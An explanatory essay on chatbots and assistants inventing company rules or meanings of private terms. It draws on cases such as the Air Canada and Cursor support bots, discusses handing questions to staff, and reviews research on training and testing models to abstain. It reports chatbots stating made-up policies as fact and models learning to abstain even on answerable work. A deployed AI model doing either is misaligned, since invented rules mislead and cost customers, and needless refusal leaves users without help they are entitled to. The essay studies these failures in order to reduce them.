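United evidently had the right date in its records, because it emailed that date to Gil. United has not said whether the bot could see her account. If the bot could, it should have looked up the expiry date of her credit instead of stating a general rule. If not, but it had the rule for each kind of credit, it could have asked how she had received the money.

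### What the customer can and can't supply

The bot could usefully have asked Gil where her credit came from, since she might well have known. She could not have told it how long United lets such credits last. In general, a bot can ask customers about their own situation, but not about the company's rules. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could not sensibly have asked Moffatt for the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

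A flagged guess also works badly, because a customer can't correct it the way an employee could correct a wrong reading of PSR. A customer who reads "I think you can apply after you travel" has nothing to check it against, and may reasonably expect the airline's own bot to know. PYMNTS similarly notes that invented policies look real when they come through a company's support channel.

A general disclaimer is even less useful than a flagged guess. United's warning applied to all of the bot's replies, so it didn't help Gil identify the one she needed to check. To protect herself, she would have had to confirm every answer with an employee, and the bot would have saved her no time.

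Bots can also make offers on a company's behalf. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's buy-back offer because the offer was too generous. Unlike Moffatt's case, this one raises the question of whether the dealer had made a binding offer. The practical remedy is still similar, because only someone with authority at the dealer could settle the price.

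### Handing the question to staff

When the bot lacks the rule, it should normally pass the question to an employee who has it or can find it. The earlier scoring rule shows roughly when this is worthwhile. Suppose staff can answer correctly 95% of the time and otherwise admit that they don't know, and that the wait takes 0.4 points off the score. Handing over the question is then worth 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55. Answering is better only if

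p − L(1 − p) > 0.55, or p > (0.55 + L) / (1 + L).

With L = 1, the bot should answer if it is more than 77.5% likely to be right. This threshold is lower than the 87.5% for an assistant with a knowledgeable user, because waiting for staff is more of a nuisance than a quick question. But L should usually be higher in customer service, since the customer probably won't catch the error and may lose hundreds of dollars. With L = 9, the threshold is 95.5%.

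The company chooses the threshold, but its bot's mistakes hurt the customer first. If the company never had to pay for those mistakes, it would have little reason to set L high. Rivers's decision made Air Canada pay for one mistake, but only after Moffatt had spent about 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Most people would probably have given up sooner, so a company that pays only when customers win a claim will still pay for few of its bot's mistakes.

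Before handing a customer over to staff, a chatbot should say which point it can't confirm. Air Canada's chatbot could have replied, "I can't confirm whether you can claim this fare after you travel. Please check with our staff before you book." This would have been more useful than a general offer to connect Moffatt with an agent. Moffatt did phone the airline that day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. If the chatbot had already answered that question, Moffatt had little reason to ask it on the phone.

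The bot should also send the employee the customer's question, the relevant account details and any rule it found, so the customer doesn't have to start again. The question has to reach the right people. A support employee at Cursor might not have known about the bug either, so several complaints about logouts in one week should have gone to the engineers. Once staff have settled a question, the company can add the answer to the bot's approved rules, along with the conditions it depends on.

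Many companies already let customers reach a person, but only if the customer asks. United's live chat starts with a bot, and customers can request an agent but may wait up to 30 minutes at busy times, according to Elliott Advocacy's *United Airlines*. A customer who has just received a clear answer has no reason to ask for an agent, so the software has to start the handover itself, for example when the bot is about to state a rule that it can't match to an approved text covering the customer's situation.

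This will sometimes send staff questions that the bot could have answered correctly. The company can reduce these referrals by approving answers to common questions in advance. If no staff are available, the bot should still say what it can't confirm, link to the relevant page and arrange for someone to reply. It shouldn't invent a rule just to give the customer an answer.

Customers may also be unable to reach a person. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, warned that bank customers could get stuck in "repetitive loops of unhelpful jargon" without access to a human representative. New York City has proposed rules under which a business that offered no specified route to human help would be presumed to be acting deceptively and unconscionably unless it could show otherwise, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*.

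Under the proposal, businesses would also have to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. This could reveal some unhelpful answers, since people often come back when their problem isn't solved, but it would miss errors that customers discover later. Moffatt applied for the discount six days after using the chatbot, and Gil learned of her expiry date a few weeks after her conversation. The logs also wouldn't show whether the employee a customer finally reached had fixed the problem.

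### How little these incidents show about frequency

These cases became public because Moffatt kept a screenshot and filed a claim, Gil kept one and contacted a television station, and the Cursor user posted on popular forums. Customers who never discovered the mistake, or who accepted the loss, left no public record. Air Canada has not disclosed how many other people received the same reply as Moffatt.

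Suppose two bots each answer a million questions about company rules in a year. One invents a rule 1% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time, so they invent 10,000 and 100 rules. Either bot could easily lead to a single news story, and a reader couldn't tell from that story which bot was a hundred times worse.

Collections of incidents have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* rests on three reports, and an error that nobody reports won't appear in the database. Complaints to a regulator cover more people but still omit those who don't complain. In Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023), Erie Meyer of the CFPB described a "huge number" of complaints from people trapped in conversations with bots. One customer had paid a fee after a chatbot wrongly said that a transfer had gone through. To calculate an error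 rate from such complaints, a researcher would also need the total number of conversations and a check of those that drew no complaint.

Errors inside companies are even less likely to become public. In December 2025, Truell said that Cursor had built an AI help desk that handled 80% of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). If that system invented a rule about expenses, an employee would probably complain to a colleague, and the company would have no reason to announce it. Controlled tests such as HERB are therefore a better source for error rates, even though their companies are fictional. A company could get a more relevant figure by having staff check a random sample of its own bot's answers, including those that drew no complaint.

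## Training a model to say it does not know

Most of the remedies so far add something to the system around the model, such as a glossary, a failure message or a route to staff. A developer can also train the model itself to say when it lacks an answer. This could help with private terms that nobody has put in a glossary, including terms at companies the developer has never heard of.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

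Most public tests of language models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, because a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, and the second guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, with 64% against 60%. If each wrong answer subtracted one point (L = 1), the first model would score 60 and the second 28.

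Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the best-known tests reward guessing, so they want those tests to penalize errors.

Rewarding only right answers during training also encourages the model to guess instead of saying it does not know.

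### R-Tuning and TruthRL

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, tried to teach a model by example to abstain. They asked it every question in a training set and recorded which ones it got right. They then used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate prepared responses. Each response gave the correct answer, with "I am sure" added if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. One drawback is that these labels describe what the model knew before the training.

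Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning instead, where the model produces its own responses and training makes the better ones more likely. Their method, first released in September 2025, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A grader gives each response +1 if it is correct, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the response's relative reward.
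4. Training makes responses with a positive relative reward more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model responds twice to a question about an acronym, once with "I don't know" and once with a wrong expansion. A two-valued reward, which gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to everything else, assigns −1 to both responses. Neither is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives (0 + 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the abstention and (−1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the wrong answer.

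| Response | Two-valued reward | Relative reward | Three-valued reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong expansion | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The method can discourage abstaining on questions the model can often answer. If two of four responses are correct, one abstains and one is wrong, the average three-valued reward is 0.25. The abstention's relative reward is then about −0.3, so the model becomes less likely to abstain on that question.

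Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on new CRAG questions, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

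Per 100 questions, TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones than the two-valued reward. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. On a harder subset that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Questions about private terms are similar, because the model can rarely answer them correctly.

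Wrong answers fell more consistently than correct answers rose. When the models had no documents, the same model's accuracy on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, the other model tested, fell by about four percentage points on average across four question sets.

### Changing the penalty for errors

TruthRL's rewards correspond to L = 1, but the harm from many mistakes at work outweighs the benefit of a right answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.

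They first checked whether telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer would be enough. They gave 11 leading models math, medical and science questions, with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of L = 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

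A different model showed a similar but smaller effect on competition math problems. Raising L from 0 to 10 lowered wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. The same trade-off appeared on medical questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on.

No single model was best at every penalty. The researchers trained one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly. This matters for a workplace assistant because the right penalty varies from task to task.

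Mohamadi and colleagues also found that asking the model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. Retrying helps with puzzles because the model may find the solution on a second attempt. But asking again what "FZ" stands for can only produce another guess, so when a model says it doesn't know a private term, the next step should be to consult a glossary or a person.

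### When a model learns to abstain on everything

High penalties can make a model abstain too often. With L = 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of even the easy puzzles early in training, though it later recovered. With L = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that TruthRL's milder rewards can cause the same collapse. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has the higher relative reward in these groups, so the model abstains more, including on questions it could have learned to answer. In the worst run, it soon abstained every time. All the responses to a question then earned the same reward, so the model had no differences in reward to learn from.

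KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses to the same question. If at least one response is correct, KARL treats the question as answerable and gives abstentions −1, the same as errors. If none is correct, abstentions get +1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this reward and the other half use one that rewards only correct answers, which keeps the model attempting answers. In the second stage, all the questions use the abstention reward.

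On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, KARL raised Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. When trained with TruthRL's rewards, the same model gave fewer wrong answers (11.5%) but also fewer correct ones (34.9%).

KARL's test would count too many acronyms as answerable. If a model guesses the right expansion 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight guesses will contain at least one right answer. The reward would treat an abstention in those groups as a mistake, even though a guess is wrong nine times out of ten.

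In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's constant abstention may be hard to reverse. As the model answers less often, training has fewer answers to reward. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but this pull weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer watching it would see an improvement.

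They also found that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty. In the earlier example with one abstention and one wrong answer, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 changes the rewards to 0 and −9. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the relative rewards are still +1 and −1. A model that rarely answers therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, rather than the 90% that a penalty of 9 requires. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the method without this division.

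As a remedy, Che and colleagues trained the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and ordinary software withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. A company could set a different threshold for each task without retraining the model. Because the model is not trained to abstain, it cannot learn from that training to abstain too often. The mathematical proof covers simplified models, and the experiments used only two language models.

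### How much to reward abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering is worthwhile if p is above | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
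|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The percentages are rough because they come from only about 100 questions. Even so, the two models behaved very differently under the same reward, so a developer can't choose a reward from its formula alone and expect the intended behavior.

Reinforcement learning didn't teach Granite to abstain on open-ended math problems. Granite had almost never abstained on them before the training (0.03% of the time), and reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes gives. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems, but got only 35% right and 26% wrong. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is better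 unless a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Ordinary phrases that an organization uses in a private sense, such as "active customer", could cause the same difficulty. Training can reward a model for saying that it doesn't recognize "FZ" because the model sometimes says so already, but it probably never says this about "active customer".

### Training compared with checking answers afterwards

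A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and check its answers before showing them to the user. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and trivia questions. It tested four versions of reinforcement learning, a prompt that stated the required confidence, and two kinds of check. The simpler check asked the original model how likely its answer was to be right, then adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers. The other used a selector, a second copy of the model trained to recognize correct answers.

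The table averages results for required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. A score above zero means a method did better than always abstaining.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score | Score on a second set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
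| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the prompt, but on the trivia questions it didn't beat the simpler check, which didn't require training the model. Three refinements gave no consistent gain: comparing more responses at a time, practicing each question at several confidence levels, and matching the penalty to the level requested. When the requested confidence rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about two percentage points.

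This doesn't refute TruthRL, since Terven and colleagues trained each version on only 504 questions and used a different grading method. But a company that can't retrain its model can reasonably check the model's answers instead. It would need to adjust the check using its own questions, because every method scored below zero on the second set, worse than always abstaining.

### Whether this training carries over to private terms

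None of these studies tested private terms. The closest evidence is R-Tuning's test on questions about made-up concepts. Models trained with R-Tuning declined 95.7% to 99.2% of these questions, compared with 1.0% to 20.6% for models with ordinary training. But declining was the correct response to every question in the set, so the test doesn't show whether a model would use a definition if it had one.

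R-Tuning can also make a model far too cautious on unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues used their own version of it to train a model on CRAG, then gave the model school math problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. A model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

Other evidence on unfamiliar questions is mixed. KARL cut Llama's wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% without losing correct ones, but TruthRL's rewards lowered correct answers on the same questions from 55.8% to 39.0%. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a model to say, after abstaining, what information was missing, reports better abstentions in most subjects but slightly lower accuracy on questions about world knowledge. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that abstention learned from questions about dates and times was hard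 to transfer to other subjects.

Training to abstain may transfer more easily to new subjects when the model learns to judge documents rather than its own memory. *GRACE* (2026) trained models to answer from supplied evidence or abstain. Models trained on one set of questions and tested on another were on average only 2 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the second set. Judging whether a passage supports an answer is much the same task in any subject, while the facts a model remembers vary by subject.

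A model trained to abstain would probably also do so on opaque terms such as "FZ", because it should have low confidence in any expansion. It may not abstain when a familiar word has a private meaning. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out hidden context, as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. A training set built from public facts leaves it out too. Its answer key would always mark "the software company" as the correct reading of Oracle, so training could make a model more confident in the public meaning.

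### Matched pairs of training examples

A developer could train a model to handle private terms directly, with matched pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same invented term and the same question, but only one includes the definition. Nobody has yet tested this with company jargon.

For example, the question could be "Which orders need a VRL?" In both examples, the documents include an email that asks a colleague to attach the VRL to the Dublin order. In the first, they also include a handbook page with the sentence "Every order above $50,000 needs a VRL, or vendor release letter," so the model should answer that orders above $50,000 need one. In the second, the handbook page lacks that sentence. The model should then say it doesn't know, rather than answer "the Dublin order," because one order doesn't establish a rule.

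What the model should do without the definition depends on what it has already tried:

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| It has a search tool and hasn't used it | Search for "VRL" |
| The search failed and the user probably knows | Ask the user |
| The search failed and nobody is available to ask | Abstain and name the missing rule |

The best evidence for this design comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. They trained Qwen3-8B on public questions, each paired with three sets of documents. The first set supported the answer, the second added distracting documents, and the third contained only the distracting documents. The model learned to answer with the first two sets and to reply "Insufficient information" with the third. They also tried leaving out parts of this training.

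| Training examples | Correct when the documents supported the answer | Answered when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Only examples with support | 66.1% | 100% |
| Only examples without support | 0% | 0% |
| Both, but the unsupported examples used documents from other questions | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Both, matched | 66.1% | 0% |

Training needs both kinds of example, because a model that sees only defined terms learns to answer every time, and one that sees only undefined terms learns to refuse every time. The examples also need to be matched, so that the two in each pair differ only in whether the definition is present. If the undefined examples used different terms and unrelated documents, the model could learn to abstain when a word looked odd or the documents were off topic.

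The perfect result in the last row may not hold for harder cases. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) also trained a model to answer or refuse according to the evidence, and the model still struggled when documents mentioned the right names but lacked the fact connecting them. The undefined half should therefore include many emails that use the term without defining it.

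The half of the training examples in which the term is defined should include difficult ones too. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) warns that a model can become too cautious if it rarely practices answering from messy evidence, and recommends adding irrelevant documents to examples that still contain the answer. In the VRL example, the developer could place the handbook page among twenty emails about other orders.

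Each invented term should have several definitions across the training set, as though different companies used it. If VRL always meant "vendor release letter", the model could memorize that meaning and give it even when the definition was missing. The terms should also vary in form. Jung and Gonen blend parts of real words, which is useful for unfamiliar-looking jargon, but a developer should add ordinary acronyms and code names like "Phoenix".

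*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) notes that training a model directly on a bare "I don't know" would teach it to give that reply every time, so the paper's training examples include the reasoning that leads to the reply. For a private term, the model could practice writing "I found an email that mentions a VRL, but nothing that says which orders need one."

The developer would also have to experiment with the proportion of unanswerable questions in the training data. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a search agent. Raising the share of unanswerable training questions from 10% to 20% increased the agent's refusals from 6.0% to 29.3% and lowered its accuracy from 48.3% to 42.5%. Mixing in some "I don't know" answers may not work at all, as with Joren and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which abstained less after training.

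Matched pairs would help less with private senses. A developer can train a model to apply a company's definition of "active customer" when the documents include it. But without that definition or another sign that the company uses the phrase in its own way, the model can't distinguish it from other ordinary phrases. Training the model to ask anyway would lead to questions about almost every sentence, so the company still has to define these terms.

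## Testing behavior on private terms

An organization that adds a glossary or switches to a newly trained model will want to check whether its assistant handles private terms better. Published tests each cover part of the problem, but they differ in which replies count as a success.

Suppose a user asks for a draft of the PSR. The assistant replies that it isn't sure what PSR stands for, assumes "project status report" and writes one. PhantomBench's rules would count this as an abstention, because the assistant makes clear that it is guessing. A recent test of programming requests counts similar replies as hallucinations, because the model went ahead despite its warning. An organization therefore has to decide whether it wants replies like this before it can use the scores from such tests.

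### AbstentionBench and later runs

In June 2025, researchers at Meta released *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest tests of abstention. It combines 20 sets of questions, some answerable and some not, on subjects from math and medicine to moral dilemmas. A question may be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the answer depends on opinion or has changed since training, the question rests on a false premise, its intent is unclear, or a necessary detail is missing. The paper's example of a missing detail is a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A question that uses "PSR" without explaining it similarly lacks a detail needed to answer it.

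AbstentionBench defines abstention as any reply that avoids answering the question directly. This includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, challenging a premise or answering only part of the question. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had trained them.

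| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy slightly but lowered abstention by 24 percentage points on average. As with Opus and "FZ", the models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their answers.

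These models are now old, but later studies found similar weaknesses. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested open reasoning models on questions from AbstentionBench and a set of math problems. All the models abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small comparison study. Those people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

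In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran parts of AbstentionBench on leading commercial models. GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9% of math problems with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62.3%. The percentages fit a sample of only 53 problems, which would make the difference three answers.

Gemini 3 abstained on only 19.6% of questions about facts that had recently changed. This may not be a fault, because the standard version of that question set treats answers that changed in late 2024 as unknowable, and a newer model could have learned them in training. A company's test would go out of date in the same way if somebody defined a term in the files after the company had marked it as undefined.

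### A value missing from a document

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, released in September 2026, comes closer to the problem of searching company files. It tested 14 models on 3,000 questions, 750 of which came with a short synthetic document about finance, law, medicine, news or technology. The researchers had replaced one value in each document with "REDACTED" and asked the model for that value.

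They also put the value back into 259 of the documents and asked again. Across 3,624 pairs of replies, the models withheld an answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present. The models did both in 95.8% of pairs. A model that declined every question would have been right only when the value was missing.

These scores are much better than those on HERB's unanswerable questions, probably because the documents were short and the word "REDACTED" showed the model that something was missing. A company's files have no such marker where a definition is missing, so a test of private terms should delete the definition without leaving a trace.

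The study also tested invented names, and models that did well on missing values didn't always do well on these. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the 14 models on missing values but tenth on invented names, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on missing values and first on invented names. Fourteen models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but a company that wants an assistant to search its files still shouldn't choose one by its PhantomBench score alone.

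### Software packages that don't exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfill as written. Many named a software package that nobody had published, such as "dotenv-vault-lite". The researchers also wrote 91 ordinary requests, which a model would fail if it refused everything. They made each one by changing a few words of an impossible request, for example by substituting a real package that does the same job.

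For 54% of the 270 requests, the models wrote code with no real basis. They refused 31% and found a sound way to help with the other 15%, such as correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 ordinary requests.

The models did worst when nothing in the request looked odd. They went along with 94% of requests for invented JavaScript packages but were fooled by only 14% of misspelled names. The hallucination rate was also higher when the request began "For our internal docs" (64%) than when it came from someone learning the language (about 43%). The researchers used only one wording for each request, so differences between the requests could explain some of that gap. A company can separate the two effects by testing every request in every wording.

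Dasu and colleagues gave full credit for replying that a package doesn't exist. Inside a company, that reply could be false, because many companies have packages they never publish. A better reply would be "I can't find that in the public registry. Is it one of your own?"

### Why one abstention rate misleads

Two hypothetical assistants each receive 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. Assistant A abstains on nearly all of them, while Assistant B usually tells the two kinds apart.

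| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 5 | 85 |
| Answerable: wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Answerable: abstained | 95 | 10 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 98 | 90 |
| Unanswerable: invented an answer | 2 | 10 |

A abstained on 98% of unanswerable questions and B on 90%, so A would rank first on a test with only those questions. But when the answer was available, A's abstention rate fell by only 3 percentage points, while B's fell by 80. Only 51% of A's abstentions were justified (98 of 193), compared with 90% of B's (90 of 100).

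With a penalty of L points for each wrong or invented answer, A scores 5 − 2L and B scores 85 − 15L. If L = 1, A scores 3 and B scores 70. A scores higher than B only when L is above about 6.2, but both scores are then below zero, so the company would do better with an assistant that never answered.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench includes answerable questions so that a model can't do well by abstaining indiscriminately. But recall doesn't count those questions, so it has to be read alongside precision, the share of abstentions that were justified.

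Real models differ almost as widely as A and B in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. Each question had two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer.

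| Model | Abstained with the correct answer available | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Removing the answer raised the abstention rates of both Astra and Fable by about 11 points, compared with an average of 5 points across all eight models. The two models therefore responded about equally to the missing answer, although the right-hand column alone makes Astra look far better at noticing it.

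The models had no documents to consult, so they may have abstained in some of the middle column's cases because they didn't know the answer. Models also wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some answers may be wrong. A test based on company files can avoid the first problem, because the tester knows whether the assistant could have found the definition.

### A test an organization could run

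A company could combine these designs into its own test. The following is a proposal that nobody has yet tried.

The company starts with 40 private terms that its staff use and asks the people responsible for each term to confirm its meaning. It then makes three copies of its files. The first defines the terms, the second uses them but leaves out the definitions, and the third doesn't mention them. Because the terms are the same in each comparison, any consistent difference in the replies should come from the files. All the terms are real, so the assistant is wrong whenever it says that one doesn't exist.

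The company adds 20 ordinary phrases that it uses in a private sense, such as "active customer", with and without their definitions in the files. It also adds 20 public terms, such as "CPU", to detect an assistant that has become too cautious.

Each term appears in a question about its meaning, a question that takes the meaning for granted and a request for action. For "PSR", these are the replies to look for:

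| What the files contain | "What does PSR mean?" | "When is the PSR due?" | "Prepare this week's PSR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition and a message with the deadline | Gives the definition | Gives the deadline | Prepares the Pipeline Status Report |
| Only the message with the deadline | Says it found no definition, or asks | Gives the deadline | Asks what the PSR is |
| No mention of the PSR | Says where it looked, or asks | Says it found no deadline | Asks what the PSR is |

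For a public term, the assistant should simply answer. It should use the company's definition of "active customer" if the files contain one. If they don't, the best realistic reply includes the definition the assistant used.

The test produces 540 replies: 360 about the 40 private terms, 120 about private senses and 60 about public terms. A company with ambiguous terms should include some of them in the test too. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, models abstained on 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of instructions that could have meant more than one object.

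### Scoring the replies

The company can extend the earlier scoring rule to cover six kinds of reply:

| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, supported by the files or public knowledge | 1 |
| Flagged guess | 1 if right, −0.2 if wrong |
| Useful question | Points for the reply that follows, minus 0.2 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Invented meaning | −L |
| False denial that the term exists | −L |

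A question is useful only if the user could plausibly answer it and the answer would help with the task. After the assistant asks, the tester supplies the definition and scores what the assistant does next. If the files already contained the definition, the assistant loses 0.2 points for asking and gains nothing.

If the assistant gives a meaning without support and doesn't flag it as a guess, that meaning counts as invented even if it is right. A wrong expansion in a draft also counts as invented, even though the user never asked for a definition. If the assistant sends a message or changes a record based on a wrong guess, it should lose the full L points even if it flagged the guess, because the user had no chance to correct the guess first.

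A false denial may do less harm than an invented meaning when the user is an experienced employee, who will probably ignore the denial. A new employee might stop looking for the term's meaning. If the company has a good idea of who will use the assistant, it could set a separate penalty for denials.

Before adding up any points, the company should report how many replies of each kind it got for each version of the files. Two departments may reasonably choose different values of L, and each can then calculate its own score from the same counts.

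### Mistakes by automatic graders

Most of these studies used software to classify the replies, and its mistakes can be larger than the differences between assistants. AbstentionBench's automatic judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It recognized 83% of the abstentions and, by implication, mistook about 9% of the other replies for abstentions. If an assistant abstained on 90 of 100 questions, this judge would count about 76 abstentions.

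A company that has measured these two rates on its own replies can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, (0.76 − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09) gives about 0.9.

The judge's instructions also included the answer key's verdict on whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced the judging. Kirichenko and colleagues report that most models rarely over-abstained. But only 54.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions were justified in a run on a smaller sample reported in Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a version of the test in a collection from the UK's AI Security Institute. The two runs used somewhat different questions, so the discrepancy may not be due to the judge.

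Flagged guesses are especially hard to classify automatically. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, a rule-based program sorted replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and correct and incorrect unhedged answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two people agreed at 0.91, but the program agreed with the final human labels at only 0.41. It did particularly badly on hedged answers and underestimated by 14 percentage points how often the models held back.

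Incomplete replies can also make test results unreliable. In the same study, a technical fault cut off about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so the model could have ranked anywhere from sixth to last of 15. Dasu and colleagues found that their judge often labeled an empty reply as a refusal. Ordinary software should therefore pick out empty and unfinished replies before anyone grades the rest.

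People can grade a test of this size, since 540 replies take nine hours at a minute each. Graders shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply, and two of them should grade some of the same replies to check that they agree.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

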